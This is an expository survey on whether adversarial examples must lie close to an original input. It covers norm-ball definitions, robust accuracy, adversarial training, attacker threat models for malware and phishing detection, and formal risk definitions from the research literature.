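# Must adversarial examples lie close to the original input? Distance-based definitions of robustness and their alternatives

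## What an adversarial example is and how closeness is measured

A classifier is a program that assigns each input a label from a fixed list, such as animal names for images or "malicious" and "benign" for files. Most modern classifiers learn to do this from labelled data, and they make mistakes. An adversarial example is an input that somebody has built to cause such a mistake. In a well-known case, which OpenAI's *Attacking machine learning with adversarial examples* (2017) reproduces, the attacker adds a faint pattern, calculated to mislead the classifier, to a photograph of a panda. The classifier then labels the image "gibbon" with high confidence, although a person still sees a panda.

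Most research concerns cases like the panda, where the altered input lies very close to an ordinary one, and much of it makes that closeness part of the definition. This gives researchers something they can measure, but it excludes inputs that a classifier gets wrong and that don't resemble any it got right. Researchers disagree about whether closeness belongs in the definition or is only a convenient limit on which adversarial examples to study.

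The parts of the problem are easiest to see in malware detection. In *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, which first appeared in 2013, Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017) attacked detectors of malicious PDF files. Such a detector converts a file into a list of numbers and uses only those numbers to make its decision. The feature space is the set of all possible lists, and the problem space is the set of working files. The detector computes a score from the list and labels the file malicious if the score passes a threshold. This label is the prediction. The ground truth is the correct label, and the oracle is whatever determines it in practice, such as a person looking at a picture or a run of the program in an isolated machine. The seed is the attacker's starting point, here a malicious file that the detector catches.

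### Two definitions

In an OpenAI post, Ian Goodfellow and five colleagues defined adversarial examples as inputs that somebody builds on purpose to make a model go wrong. This definition doesn't mention an original input or a distance from one. Gilmer, Adams, Goodfellow and colleagues (2018) adopted it in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* because it focuses on who supplied the input and doesn't require the input itself to be special. They acknowledged that much of the recent literature used a narrower definition.

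The narrower definition needs a classifier f, a distance measure D and a limit ε. An input x′ is an adversarial example for a seed x with ground truth y if

f(x) = y,  f(x′) ≠ y,  and D(x, x′) ≤ ε.

This form grew out of two papers that used distance for different reasons. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) coined the term "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, but set no limit ε on the size of the change. They took an image and a wrong label and searched for the smallest change that would produce that label. For every network and every sample they tried, they found a change that was hard to see. They reasoned that a tiny change to a picture does not normally change what it shows, so a classifier that changes its answer must be wrong. They also found that the size of a change predicts little about the damage it does. Random noise strong enough to make handwritten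 digits barely readable still left 51% of them correctly classified, while calculated changes about a sixteenth as strong brought accuracy to zero.

Biggio's group limited how far an input could be changed, to represent the attacker's effort. A spammer who alters too many words can no longer get the message across, so the analyst caps the number of altered words and raises the cap to model a stronger attacker. The same limit can be justified separately as a way to preserve the input's true label. Neither justification supports the limit when a large change keeps the true label and takes the attacker little effort.

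*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) gives both definitions, placing the broad one under the attacker's goals and the distance limit under the attacker's capabilities. Goals and capabilities are parts of the threat model, a description of what the attacker wants, knows and can do. This makes closeness an assumption about the attacker, which a defender can get wrong. The paper names malware as a case where the changes may not need to be small, because the attacker only needs the program to keep its behaviour and escape detection.

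Other authors are stricter about closeness. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) discuss hidden voice commands, sounds that a speech recogniser treats as instructions but people do not hear as speech. They add in a footnote that, strictly speaking, these are not adversarial examples, since they do not resemble the original input. Under the 2017 wording, hidden voice commands do count. One argument for the stricter usage is that errors on nearby inputs are more surprising. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) remarks that a wrong answer "may sound trivial" when the new input looks nothing like the old one. That is a fair reason for a scientist to study nearby errors, but it matters much less to somebody running a malware filter, who has to deal with unsurprising errors too.

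Other definitions replace the distance test with a check of the oracle's label for x′. *Adversarial Risk and Robustness* (2018) distinguishes definitions that use the ground truth from those that only compare the model's predictions on x and x′.

### Measuring the distance

To measure a distance, researchers treat each input as a list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel, and subtract one list from the other. They then reduce the list of differences v to a single number, usually with an Lp norm:

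‖v‖p = (|v₁|^p + |v₂|^p + … + |vₙ|^p)^(1/p)

Carlini and Wagner describe the three Lp distances in common use. L2 is ordinary straight-line distance. L∞ is the largest change to any single entry, which is the limit of the Lp formula as p grows. L0 is the number of entries that changed, and it keeps the name although the formula does not strictly apply.

Take a strip of four pixels, (0, 1, 0, 0), with one bright spot, on a scale with some room above 1.

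| Change | Result | L0 | L2 | L∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move the spot one place to the right | (0, 0, 1, 0) | 2 | about 1.41 | 1 |
| Add 0.1 to every pixel | (0.1, 1.1, 0.1, 0.1) | 4 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

The shift keeps the pattern of a single bright spot on a dark background, yet it is seven times as large as the brightening in L2 and ten times as large in L∞. The brightening is larger in L0, but only because changing every pixel, however slightly, gives the maximum L0 distance.

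A norm ball is the set of all inputs within a distance ε of a seed. In the example, an L∞ ball contains the shifted strip only if ε is at least 1, and a ball that large contains every strip with entries between 0 and 1, including the exact negative of the original. So no value of ε includes the harmless shift but excludes the negative.

Carlini and Wagner, who use these norms, write that no distance metric matches human perception perfectly and leave finding a better one to future work. *Cost-Sensitive Robustness against Adversarial Examples* (2018) begins with the idea of a "visually indistinguishable" input but notes that this is hard to define rigorously, so it uses L∞ as the most popular alternative. Studies with human viewers have since tested how well distance reflects changes in an input's meaning.

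The balls used in practice are very small. CIFAR-10 is a standard set of 32-by-32 colour images, each a list of 3,072 numbers. The usual L∞ limit for it is 8/255, or eight steps on a colour channel's 256-level scale. The corners of that ball are its farthest points from the original image, and they are only about 1.74 away in L2, while two random points in the space of possible images are typically about 22.6 apart. The ball fills less than one part in 10^3,690 of that space's volume.

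### Robust accuracy and adversarial training

Ordinary accuracy is the share of test inputs that a classifier labels correctly. Robust accuracy sets a harder condition. For n test inputs xᵢ with true labels yᵢ, it is

(1/n) × the number of i for which f(xᵢ + δ) = yᵢ for every δ with ‖δ‖p ≤ ε.

An image counts toward robust accuracy only if the classifier labels every point in the ball around it correctly. Nobody can check every point, and exact computation is NP-hard (roughly, no known method does it efficiently in general) even for networks with a single layer. Researchers therefore run strong attacks inside the ball and count the images that the classifier still labels correctly. A better attack might fool it on some of these images, so the published figure is an upper bound on the true robust accuracy.

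Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, turned this procedure into a public leaderboard. They run AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks, with ε = 8/255 for L∞ and 0.5 for L2 on CIFAR-10, and 4/255 for L∞ on the larger images of ImageNet. In their published snapshot, the leading CIFAR-10 model had 92.23% ordinary accuracy and 66.56% robust accuracy under L∞. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, report that a standard network with no defence against adversarial examples had higher ordinary accuracy, 94.78%, but zero robust accuracy.

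Such a score gives limited information about inputs outside the ball. Croce and colleagues call robustness to small Lp changes necessary but not sufficient. Carlini and colleagues defend the measure on similar terms. They argue that a model that fails inside the ball will almost certainly fail against more realistic attackers too, but that success inside it does not carry over. A low score is therefore bad news under any definition of robustness, while a high score is harder to interpret because the test covers only inputs inside the ball.

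The main way to raise the score is adversarial training, which the OpenAI post describes as brute force: generate a lot of adversarial examples and train the model to get them right. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave it a standard form. With θ for the model's adjustable parameters, L for the loss (a number that grows as the prediction gets worse) and S for the set of changes open to the attacker, training looks for

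min over θ of the average, over the data, of [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ].

The inner maximum is the attack. It starts at a random point in the ball, repeatedly takes a small step in the direction that raises the loss, and moves the point back to the ball whenever a step leaves it. The outer minimum is ordinary training on the results. Mądry's group reached 89% accuracy under their strongest attacks on handwritten digits and 46% on CIFAR-10. The formula works with any set S, and any guarantee it gives covers only that set. The group used the L∞ ball and named fuller notions of perceptual similarity as a direction for future research.

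The norm ball is still the usual way to define closeness. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SDM*, which presents a new attack, define an adversarial example as an input that the model mislabels and that lies within an Lp limit of the original. Khan, Gehring and Paaßen (2026) work on defence in *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* and confine the attacker to the same kind of ball. In work on models that control robots, *Capability and Robustness Cannot Both Be Free* (2026) calls L∞-bounded attack "the field-standard threat model". Zhao (2026) is the most explicit, giving a definition that "deliberately includes the norm" in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on deep learning theory. Zhao grants that neither L2 nor L∞ models human perception perfectly, but values them because each makes the threat model mathematically explicit.

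### Evolutionary search

The attack inside adversarial training follows the model's gradient, which indicates how to change each number slightly to raise the loss fastest. Evolutionary search doesn't require a gradient. It starts with a population of candidates, which may be copies of one seed or entirely random. The program makes randomly altered copies of them and, in many variants, also combines parts of two candidates. It then scores every candidate, keeps the better ones, and repeats the cycle for many generations. The candidates are usually strings of numbers or symbols in a genetic algorithm, and programs or other tree-shaped structures in genetic programming.

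The method suits problems where a gradient is unavailable or meaningless. Modifying a file is one example, because its instructions cannot be changed by fractional amounts. The method requires only a way to generate variants and a way to score them. The score can combine, for example, the classifier's output and an oracle's check of whether the variant still works as intended.

Small changes can also add up over an evolutionary search. The usual gradient attacks return to the allowed ball around the original input whenever they leave it, but an evolutionary search has no such limit unless its designer adds one or makes distance part of the score. After a few hundred generations, a candidate may be far from the original input or may have barely moved. When distance is not constrained or scored, it is a result of the experiment, so these searches provide useful evidence on whether adversarial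 examples must lie close to the original input.

### Two meanings of "far"

"Far from the original" can mean far from the input's seed or far from every known input, such as every item in the training and test data. If the seed is a known input, anything far from every known input is also far from its seed. But an input can be far from its seed and still close to another known input. For example, an attacker could alter a photograph of a cat until it closely resembled a different photograph in the same collection.

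Biggio's group noticed that using gradient descent to lower the detector's score could lead their attack into regions with almost no training data, where the score is unreliable and an apparent success might fail against the real detector. So they added a term that draws the candidate towards known benign samples, even though this requires more changes to the seed and leaves the result farther from it.

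The choice of space matters for both meanings. Two files with mostly different contents may still produce nearly the same features, so a variant may be far from its seed in problem space but close to it in feature space.

Gilmer and colleagues ask where the initial example in research on small changes comes from and whether the attacker gets to choose it. An attacker can also build an input from scratch. Such an input has no seed, meaning no correctly classified original to measure from, so its closeness can only be measured as its distance to known inputs.

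Salvatore and colleagues produced inputs like this using gradients instead of evolution. They started from random noise and adjusted it until the network gave a chosen class a probability above 0.9. The resulting images still looked like noise to people, and they were not rare. For a standard CIFAR-10 network, the images that it confidently placed in a class varied along about 3,060 of the 3,072 dimensions, while real photographs of that class varied along roughly 10. Random noise of this size typically lies at an L2 distance of at least 16 from any given image, roughly nine times as far as the corner of the usual norm ball.

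Even under the broad definition, such an image is an adversarial example only if the oracle that sets the ground truth may answer "none of these". The network has to pick one of ten classes, and noise belongs to none of them, so without that option "cat" is not a mistake. Malicious files avoid this problem because running one in an isolated machine can show that it still does harm, however strange its contents look.

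## What attackers are free to submit

Malware authors don't care how much a file changes as long as it still does its job. Other attackers may be more constrained, depending on what they want and who is watching. Gilmer and colleagues treated the subject as a game between an attacker and a defender and asked what limits real attackers face. They found no security problem that matched the usual rules, under which the attacker receives a random input and may change it only slightly.

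### Five sets of rules

Their rules differ on whether the attacker chooses the starting point and on what must be true of the finished input.

| Rules | Starting point | Condition on the finished input |
|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable perturbation | A random input, not the attacker's choice | People cannot tell it from the original |
| Content-preserving perturbation | A random input, not the attacker's choice | It keeps the original's content, whatever else changes |
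| Non-suspicious input | Anything | It looks to a person like a real input |
| Content-constrained input | Anything | It carries a certain kind of content, or still works as intended |
| Unconstrained input | Anything | None |

A limit on the distance from the seed restricts attackers very little when they can start from any input, because they can pick another seed or use none.

The group's example of a content-preserving perturbation is pirated sport. Someone who illegally streams a pay-per-view boxing match has to get past software that compares streams with copyrighted video. The stream has to show that match, but it needn't look like the original broadcast. The viewers are complicit and will put up with odd cropping or a recording of a television screen. Attacks of this kind don't require complicit viewers, though. A harasser who uploads compromising pictures of someone needs the victim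 to be recognisable but has no reason to hide the editing.

Face recognition provides an example of the non-suspicious input. A building's cameras look for people on a banned list, while guards, who don't know those faces, watch for odd behaviour. Anyone on the list can try to enter in any disguise that passes for a real, mostly uncovered face. The guards have never seen the undisguised face, so its distance from the disguise doesn't affect whether they become suspicious. If the building has no guards, the attacker doesn't need to look normal.

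Spam and malware are the content-constrained cases. A spammer needs the advertisement to reach the reader, and a malware author needs a program that runs and delivers its payload. To get past the filter, some spammers put the advertisement in a picture they compose from scratch, without a seed image. The picture's distance from the nearest known image doesn't matter to them.

Gilmer's group illustrated unconstrained input with a thief trying to unlock a stolen phone that recognises its owner's face. The thief can hold anything in front of the phone. This does require a physical object, but the group treated that as a separate restriction, which can apply under any of the rules.

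They were "unable to find a compelling example that required indistinguishability". Subtle changes can help an attacker escape notice for longer or deny wrongdoing more easily, but an attacker who can't make an invisible change can usually settle for a visible one. The group described their scenarios as sketches and allowed that a real case might turn up later, so their failed search doesn't prove that none exists. Still, the burden of producing such a case falls on anyone who defends the small-change rule on security grounds.

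### Attacks that need no subtlety

Gilmer's group counted well over fifty recent papers on defences that used the standard rules. Few of them discussed a real attacker at any length. The group collected the examples of attackers that did appear and asked whether someone with each attacker's goal would bother to make a subtle change.

The most common example was a stop sign altered so that self-driving cars misread it. A faint alteration takes effort and expertise, and it may fail on the system in the car or when the light or viewing angle changes. Knocking the sign over is easier, requires no knowledge of machine learning and works under all those conditions. Wind also knocks signs over, so a car's designers have to plan for missing signs anyway. This argument is about the attacker's motives. It shows that protection against faint alterations would leave the junction about as dangerous as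 before. It doesn't show that classifiers fail far from known inputs, because a fallen sign need not involve a labelling error.

Attacks on licence plate readers come closer to requiring subtle changes. A driver who wants speed cameras to misread a plate has some reason to keep it looking normal, in case the police stop the car. Gilmer and colleagues conceded this but replied that people may review the photographs, so the driver would do better with a method that also keeps people from reading the plate correctly. They were harsher about two papers that defended malware detectors against changes to a few entries of the feature list. They found it implausible that malware authors would start from a randomly chosen malicious file, let alone care how many features they changed.

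An attacker may not need to change an input at all. In the test set attack, the attacker submits ordinary inputs until the classifier gets one wrong. Defences that raise robust accuracy often make this attack easier because they lower accuracy on ordinary inputs. The leading CIFAR-10 model in the RobustBench snapshot mislabels about one ordinary image in 13, compared with about one in 19 for the undefended network.

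Ian Goodfellow, one of the group, gave a different view in the same paper. The number of errors matters less for security, he argued, than whether attackers can find them easily and repeat them. A defender should therefore estimate how often attacks will come. Suppose a defence costs c points of accuracy on ordinary inputs and gains g points on attacked ones, and a share p of all inputs comes from attackers. The defence is worth having if

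p × g > (1 − p) × c, which means p > c / (c + g).

For one defence tested on ImageNet, the break-even share was 7.1%, so the defence gained about 13 points of accuracy under attack for each point of ordinary accuracy it lost. This calculation assumes that attackers stay within the norm ball and use the attack from the test. If they have a more effective option, the gain g shrinks and the break-even share rises.

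### The ball as a toy problem

Goodfellow (2018), in *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, accepted most of this criticism but still defended the norm ball as a research tool. He did not want the definition of an adversarial example to require closeness to an original input. His own example was an unaltered phone photograph of an apple in a mesh bag, an odd setting he had sought out to fool a vision model. The model's only tag for it was "material".

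His case for the ball rests on labels. To score a classifier on a new input, a researcher has to know the right answer, and paying people to label every attack image is slow and expensive. The ball supplies answers for free. If ε is small enough that no permitted change alters what a picture shows, then

truth(x′) = truth(x) for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖p ≤ ε,

and every point in the ball inherits the label of its centre. On this account ε should be as large as the condition allows, because a larger ball tests the classifier on more inputs. Goodfellow called it a common misconception that the aim is to keep changes imperceptible. He would rather test on every possible input, if he had a way to label them all.

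How far an image can be changed and still be assumed to keep its label depends on the norm. Goodfellow compared images from MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits whose pixels run from 0 to 1. Excluding the 1s, many of which look like 7s, the closest two images of different digits in L2 were a 4 and a 9, 2.83 apart. A 4 with random noise of up to 0.3 per pixel was still clearly a 4, yet it was 4.8 from the clean version. An L2 ball large enough to include the noisy 4 would therefore include a different digit when centred on some images. L∞ works better here, because the noise measures 0.3 and the closest pair of different digits is 0.76 apart. But the L∞ radius must stay below 0.5, because a ball of that radius around any digit contains a uniformly grey square, which shows no digit.

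Researchers use a distance ball around the original input as a substitute for an oracle when consulting one for the true label is impractical. For malware, Goodfellow suggested looking at code changes that preserve the program's function. Running the modified file in an isolated machine can check whether its function is preserved, however much the file differs from the original. Experiments that evolve malware variants rely on this kind of check.

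He called the ball "the drosophila of adversarial machine learning", after the fruit fly that geneticists study because it is convenient. He had hoped a simple method would solve this toy problem and also work on inputs that are harder to score. Instead, the best results came from training directly on the toy problem's own measure, and by his own account in 2018, those defences did not hold up outside the ball.

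Carlini and colleagues add two reasons for the ball that don't involve an attacker. First, a stated limit makes a defence's claim refutable, because anyone can disprove it by finding an error within the limit. By the same convention, an error outside the limit is useful to know about but doesn't count as breaking the defence. Second, they want to find rare failures. A million random trials have less than a 0.1% chance of exposing a failure that occurs once in a billion trials, whereas a deliberate search may find it quickly. Both reasons justify searching a precisely defined set of inputs, but that set doesn't have to be a ball.

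### Is it at least a minimum test?

Carlini and colleagues hold that failure inside the ball predicts failure against realistic attackers. Whether they are right depends on how B, the set of inputs in the ball, overlaps with A, the set of inputs a particular attacker could send. If all of B lies inside A, the attacker could use every error in B, so passing the test is necessary for safety. Passing is sufficient only if all of A lies inside B.

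The first condition is plausible for an attacker who uploads image files, since they can change pixels however they like, including by small amounts. The test is therefore necessary, but it is far from sufficient. Gilmer and colleagues altered only the background of digit images, leaving the digits readable, and the accuracy of a classifier that Mądry's group had trained to resist L∞ changes fell to zero. They also drew a line at a random angle across each image, without using any knowledge of the model, and typically needed about six tries to cause an error.

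With malware or network traffic, the first condition can fail as well, because a ball in feature space contains lists of numbers that no working file or real connection would produce. A detector might make all its errors on those. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) describes the features used to detect network intrusion as highly correlated and constrained, which makes gradient attacks on them harder to carry out. If the ball contains impossible inputs and leaves out possible ones, passing the test is neither necessary nor sufficient for resisting real attacks.

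Attackers also may not find all the errors that exist. Researchers usually search the ball with full access to the model, while outsiders have to send queries and look at the answers. Papers on query-based attacks report success rates above 95% with fewer than 1,000 queries, but *Do Not Overestimate Black-Box Attacks* found these attacks less effective on commercial cloud services. *SpacePhish* (Apruzzese, Conti and Yuan, 2022) tested 12 attacks on detectors of phishing websites, which imitate real sites to steal passwords. The realistic attacks worsened detection by 3 to 10%, and the most realistic ones had no effect on some detectors.

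Carlini and colleagues would not want defenders to be reassured by this. They follow an old rule of security engineering that a defence should hold even if the attacker knows exactly how it works, because designs rarely stay secret. The rule is a good reason to test defences against attackers with full access, but not to test them on impossible inputs, since an attacker who knows everything about a detector still can't send it a file that cannot exist.

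The minimum-test argument also gives little help in choosing between models. Even the best model in the RobustBench snapshot makes errors inside the ball, so strictly speaking they all fail the test. A buyer wants to know whether the model with the higher score is safer, and the argument doesn't settle that. Tramèr and Boneh report that training against one kind of change can even leave a model more vulnerable to other kinds. Where the test is necessary, it is a good reason to look inside the ball, but not a reason to stop calling errors found elsewhere "adversarial examples".

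### What real attackers send

In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) looked for evidence of what attackers do in practice. They found no incident caused by adversarial examples in the AI Incident Database, a public record of harm involving AI systems. They then obtained data from a security company whose phishing detector uses deep learning. In July 2022, the detector was uncertain about roughly 9,000 phishing pages, which experts had to sort by hand.

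Apruzzese and colleagues found that the vast majority of these pages differed from everything in the detector's training data. The pages were therefore far from every known input, not just from a seed, although the group judged this by inspection and reported no distances. The group then examined a small subset of the remaining pages, and the archive published with *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* contains screenshots of 100 evasive ones. The tricks in them were decades old. The group said it could not yet prove that real attackers compute gradients.

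"Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients" argues that attackers use simple tactics because they choose whatever works for the least money and effort. The classifier is also often only one part of a larger system. Facebook's spam defence, one of the paper's case studies, has several layers that combine machine learning with other methods, and a spammer has to get past all of them. Research seldom measures the money or effort an attack requires. Of 88 papers on attacking or defending machine learning at four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021, three gave a cost in money, and none counted human effort.

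The July sample may leave out the detector's worst mistakes. *Do Users fall for Real Adversarial Phishing?* (Draganovic, Dambra and colleagues, 2023) describes a commercial detector that compares a page's appearance with the genuine sites of well-known brands. It classifies a page as phishing if the page strongly resembles a brand's site but isn't the real one, and as harmless if the page resembles no brand. Only pages in between go to a human. If the July detector worked in the same way, the sample left out every phishing page that the detector had confidently classified as harmless.

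That design also changes which distance matters. A phishing page has to look enough like a bank's real page to deceive a customer, but differ enough that the detector doesn't match the two. The attacker tries to stay close to somebody else's harmless page, which is not a seed in the usual sense. The attacker may never have had a phishing page that the detector caught. Draganovic and colleagues showed some pages from the in-between group to 126 people without mentioning phishing. Most pages in that group were poorly made, and participants easily recognised some of the poorly made ones they saw as phishing. A few well-made pages deceived nearly everybody, including people with IT expertise.

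Results from a much larger sample are more mixed. Ji, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Effectiveness and Robustness of Visual Similarity-based Phishing Detection Models*, collected 451,514 real phishing pages from July 2021 to July 2023, imitating 270 brands. They ran research detectors on the pages and reviewed by hand 1,000 misses from each of six detectors. Four of the six recognise logos, so the reviewers could sort those 4,000 misses by what had happened to the logo. Of these, 60% had visible differences, such as a changed or missing logo, and 40% had a logo that looked much like the real one. Many of the lookalikes came from one detector, whose misses are poor evidence because it also flagged 94% of legitimate pages as phishing. Without that detector, the share of lookalikes falls to 32%.

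That is still a sizeable minority, and the best sign in these studies that small changes may matter in practice. Many of the lookalike logos scored just below the detector's threshold for recognising them. Ji and colleagues suggest that some attackers may be making subtle changes on purpose. But the attackers had never faced these detectors, which the researchers had retrained and run on saved pages. A detector can miss a page that wasn't designed to evade it, and some of the visible differences may come from careless copying.

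In *A Closer Look At Modern Evasive Phishing Emails*, Boulila, Dacier and colleagues studied 1,551 malicious emails that got through every filter at five companies over ten months. Most belonged to small, carefully prepared campaigns. Much of the preparation went into keeping security software from seeing the malicious page, for instance by showing harmless content to any visitor that looked automated. A classifier that labels this content harmless is correct. Like the fallen stop sign, this attack succeeds without an adversarial example under either definition, and no distance measure would detect it.

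Boulila and colleagues could only study emails that a recipient had noticed and reported. The other samples have the same bias in some form, because somebody had to recognise each page as phishing before a researcher could count it. Even so, the thousands of crude or unfamiliar pages that a detector missed or could not classify confidently show that attackers don't need to stay close to an original input. The absence of gradient-based attacks from the samples is weaker evidence that attackers don't use them, since a page with a nearly invisible alteration would look like any other phishing page to the analyst who found it. The 2026 paper on network intrusion repeats a statement from earlier work by Apruzzese and others that nobody has concrete evidence of a real attacker using gradients to evade a detector, but it adds no new observations. The phishing pages date from 2021 to 2023, and if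 attackers choose methods by cost, their choices will change as the more elaborate ones get cheaper.

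## Formal definitions of robustness with and without a distance limit

An attacker may submit a page or file unlike anything in the classifier's training data. Such an input has no nearby original to supply its label, so a definition of robustness has to specify which label is correct.

### Three ways to count a mistake

*Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, by Dimitrios Diochnos, Saeed Mahloujifar and Mohammad Mahmoody, sorts the existing definitions by what they compare with the classifier's answer. Here f is the classifier, c is the ground truth, x is the original input and x′ is an altered version within distance ε of x.

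| Definition | Condition on x′ | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction change | f(x′) ≠ f(x) | The classifier changes its answer |
| Corrupted instance | f(x′) ≠ c(x) | Its answer on x′ is wrong for the original |
| Error region | f(x′) ≠ c(x′) | Its answer on x′ is wrong for x′ itself |

Each definition has a matching risk, which is the share of inputs x for which some x′ within ε meets the condition. Learning theorists also call the corrupted-instance version "constant in the ball", because the classifier has to give the original's label throughout the ball, and the error-region version "exact in the ball", because it has to match the truth at every point in it. *On the Hardness of Robust Classification* (2019) sets out both terms, and Gourdeau (2023) compares them at length in *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks*.

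Robust accuracy, the score on the RobustBench leaderboard, is one minus the corrupted-instance risk. Muthukumar, Pal and colleagues (2025) point out in *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* that robust accuracy measures whether the classifier's answers are stable rather than whether they are correct.

A one-dimensional example shows how the definitions differ. Suppose inputs are spread evenly between −1 and 1, and the true label is "positive" above 0 and "negative" below. The classifier switches at 0.1 instead, so it mislabels the 5% of inputs between 0 and 0.1. Let the distance limit ε be 0.2.

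- **Prediction change:** the attacker can change the answer for any input within 0.2 of the classifier's boundary, from −0.1 to 0.3. That stretch is 0.4 long in a range of 2, so the risk is 0.20.
- **Corrupted instance:** a positive input counts if the attacker can move it down to 0.1, which covers 0 to 0.3. A negative input counts if the attacker can move it above 0.1, which covers −0.1 to 0. The risk is again 0.20.
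- **Error region:** an input counts if it lies within 0.2 of the mislabelled stretch, so between −0.2 and 0.3. The risk is 0.25.

The extra 0.05 comes from inputs between −0.2 and −0.1. For example, an attacker can move −0.15 to 0.05, where the true label is "positive" but the classifier still outputs "negative". Neither of the other definitions counts such cases, called invariance-based adversarial examples, because the classifier's output hasn't changed and still matches the original input's label.

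Despite the matching scores of 0.20, some individual results are odd. Moving −0.05 to 0.15 counts as a successful attack under both the prediction-change and corrupted-instance definitions, even though the classifier labels 0.15 correctly. In *Get Global Guarantees*, Mu and Lim (2025) ask a related question, whether an original input that the classifier mislabels should count as the adversarial example of a correctly labelled neighbour. Here, that would make the mislabelled input 0.05 an adversarial example of 0.15. They keep the usual definition but write that researchers have never agreed on which measure truly represents robustness.

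According to Diochnos and colleagues, all three definitions agree if the classifier is right on every original input and no permitted change alters the true label. If only the second condition holds, the corrupted-instance and error-region definitions still agree. A small ε can make that condition plausible, but in the example the condition fails for inputs near 0.

### Removing the limit

The table adds a perfect classifier, which switches at 0, and a useless one that always answers "positive".

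| Classifier | Limit ε | Prediction change | Corrupted instance | Error region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switches at 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| Perfect | 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 |
| Always "positive" | 0.2 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Switches at 0.1 | None | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Perfect | None | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Always "positive" | None | 0 | 0.50 | 1 |

Even with the limit, the perfect classifier has a risk of 0.20 under two of the definitions. Without the limit, its risk is 1 under both, which is higher than the risk of the classifier that ignores its input. Gourdeau states the general result that once the ball covers the whole input space, a constant classifier has the lowest corrupted-instance risk.

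Corrupted-instance risk can penalize a correct rule even when only the smallest possible change is allowed. Gourdeau's example is a rule that labels a string of bits by whether it contains an odd number of ones, so flipping any bit changes the true label. With one flip allowed and random strings as inputs, the correct rule has a risk of 1, and a constant answer has a risk of one half.

A researcher can't just remove the distance limit from the usual definition, because without it correct answers can count as failures. Of the three definitions, only the error-region one still makes sense without the limit, and it becomes mostly uninformative. Its risk is 1 if the classifier makes any error that an attacker could reach and 0 otherwise, so a detector with one obscure flaw would get the same score as a detector that fails constantly.

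Distance can still be a useful measurement when the definition sets no limit on it. Diochnos and colleagues define error-region robustness as the average distance from an input to the nearest error. In the example, this average is about 0.45 for the classifier that switches at 0.1 and infinite for the perfect one. Every error counts, however far it is from the input, and the distance only measures how much an attacker would have to change the input to reach the nearest one.

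They also prove how short that distance can be. For random strings of 10,000 bits and any classifier that is wrong on 1% of them, an attacker who may flip about 234 bits, or 2.3% of the string, can reach a real error from 99% of starting points. They acknowledge that the proof covers uniformly distributed strings and doesn't carry over to photographs or speech. Still, it shows that a classifier with a low error rate can have errors close to almost every input, and this result doesn't depend on a questionable definition.

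The usual definitions can also make a classifier look safer than it is. The paper demonstrates this with rules that output "yes" only if every feature on a list is present. Suppose a file is malicious if it has four particular features, and a detector flags it only if it has those four and 36 others. If each feature is independently present in half of all files, 1 file in 16 is malicious and the detector misses nearly all the malicious ones.

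If the attacker can change two features, almost no file is within reach of being flagged, so the prediction-change risk is practically zero and the corrupted-instance risk stays at about 6%, the ordinary error rate. The detector's answers are very stable because it hardly ever flags a file. But the error-region risk is 69%. Eleven in 16 files have at least two of the four harmful features, and adding the missing ones produces a malicious file that the detector passes. This kind of mistake is realistic, since a classic learning method that starts with every feature on the list and drops those the data contradict often ends with a list that is too long.

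### Requiring the true label to stay the same

*Fundamental questions on robustness and accuracy for classical and quantum learning algorithms* (Liu, 2026) covers the same three definitions under the heading "Definition zoo". Liu warns that authors often confuse them and then make claims that only seem to contradict each other. One long-running argument, over whether a classifier must lose ordinary accuracy to become robust, depends partly on which definition is used.

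Several theoretical papers had concluded that accuracy and robustness must conflict. In *Revisiting Adversarial Risk*, Suggala, Prasad and colleagues (2018) found this hard to reconcile with human vision, which is both accurate and robust. They traced the conclusion to the assumption that the true label stays the same throughout the ε-ball around an input. If two inputs with different labels lie within ε of each other, an accurate classifier has to change its answer between them, but the usual definition counts that change as an error.

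Their definition adds the missing condition. With c standing for a reference classifier, such as human vision, x′ is an adversarial example for x if

f(x) = c(x),  c(x′) = c(x),  f(x′) ≠ c(x),  and ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε.

An original input that the classifier already gets wrong counts as an ordinary error. In the one-dimensional example, the classifier that switches at 0.1 now has a risk of 0.10, from the inputs between 0.1 and 0.3, and the perfect classifier has a risk of 0. Suggala's group proved that if c is the best possible classifier for the task, minimising ordinary error and this new risk together gives a classifier with the lowest possible ordinary error, so there is no trade-off between the two.

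Under the old definition, they could prove the same result only with a margin condition, which requires that practically no input lie within ε of a point where the best answer changes. Without this condition, putting enough weight on robustness lowers accuracy. They checked this on artificial data in two squares, with a margin of 1. The labels were noisy, so even the best classifier would be wrong 30% of the time. Linear classifiers trained against changes of up to 1 reached that 30% error rate, but the error rose above 30% when the changes were larger and robustness was given enough weight.

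These proofs assume unlimited data and allow the classifier to be any function. They remove an argument that the trade-off is unavoidable, but they don't explain why the robust models on public leaderboards are less accurate than ordinary ones. That could come from too little data or from networks that cannot represent the best classifier. Suggala's group left open whether the standard image datasets satisfy the margin condition at commonly used values of ε. They also showed that the problem can persist under the new definition. In one of their constructions, a classifier within two percentage points of the lowest possible error has an adversarial risk of at least 95%.

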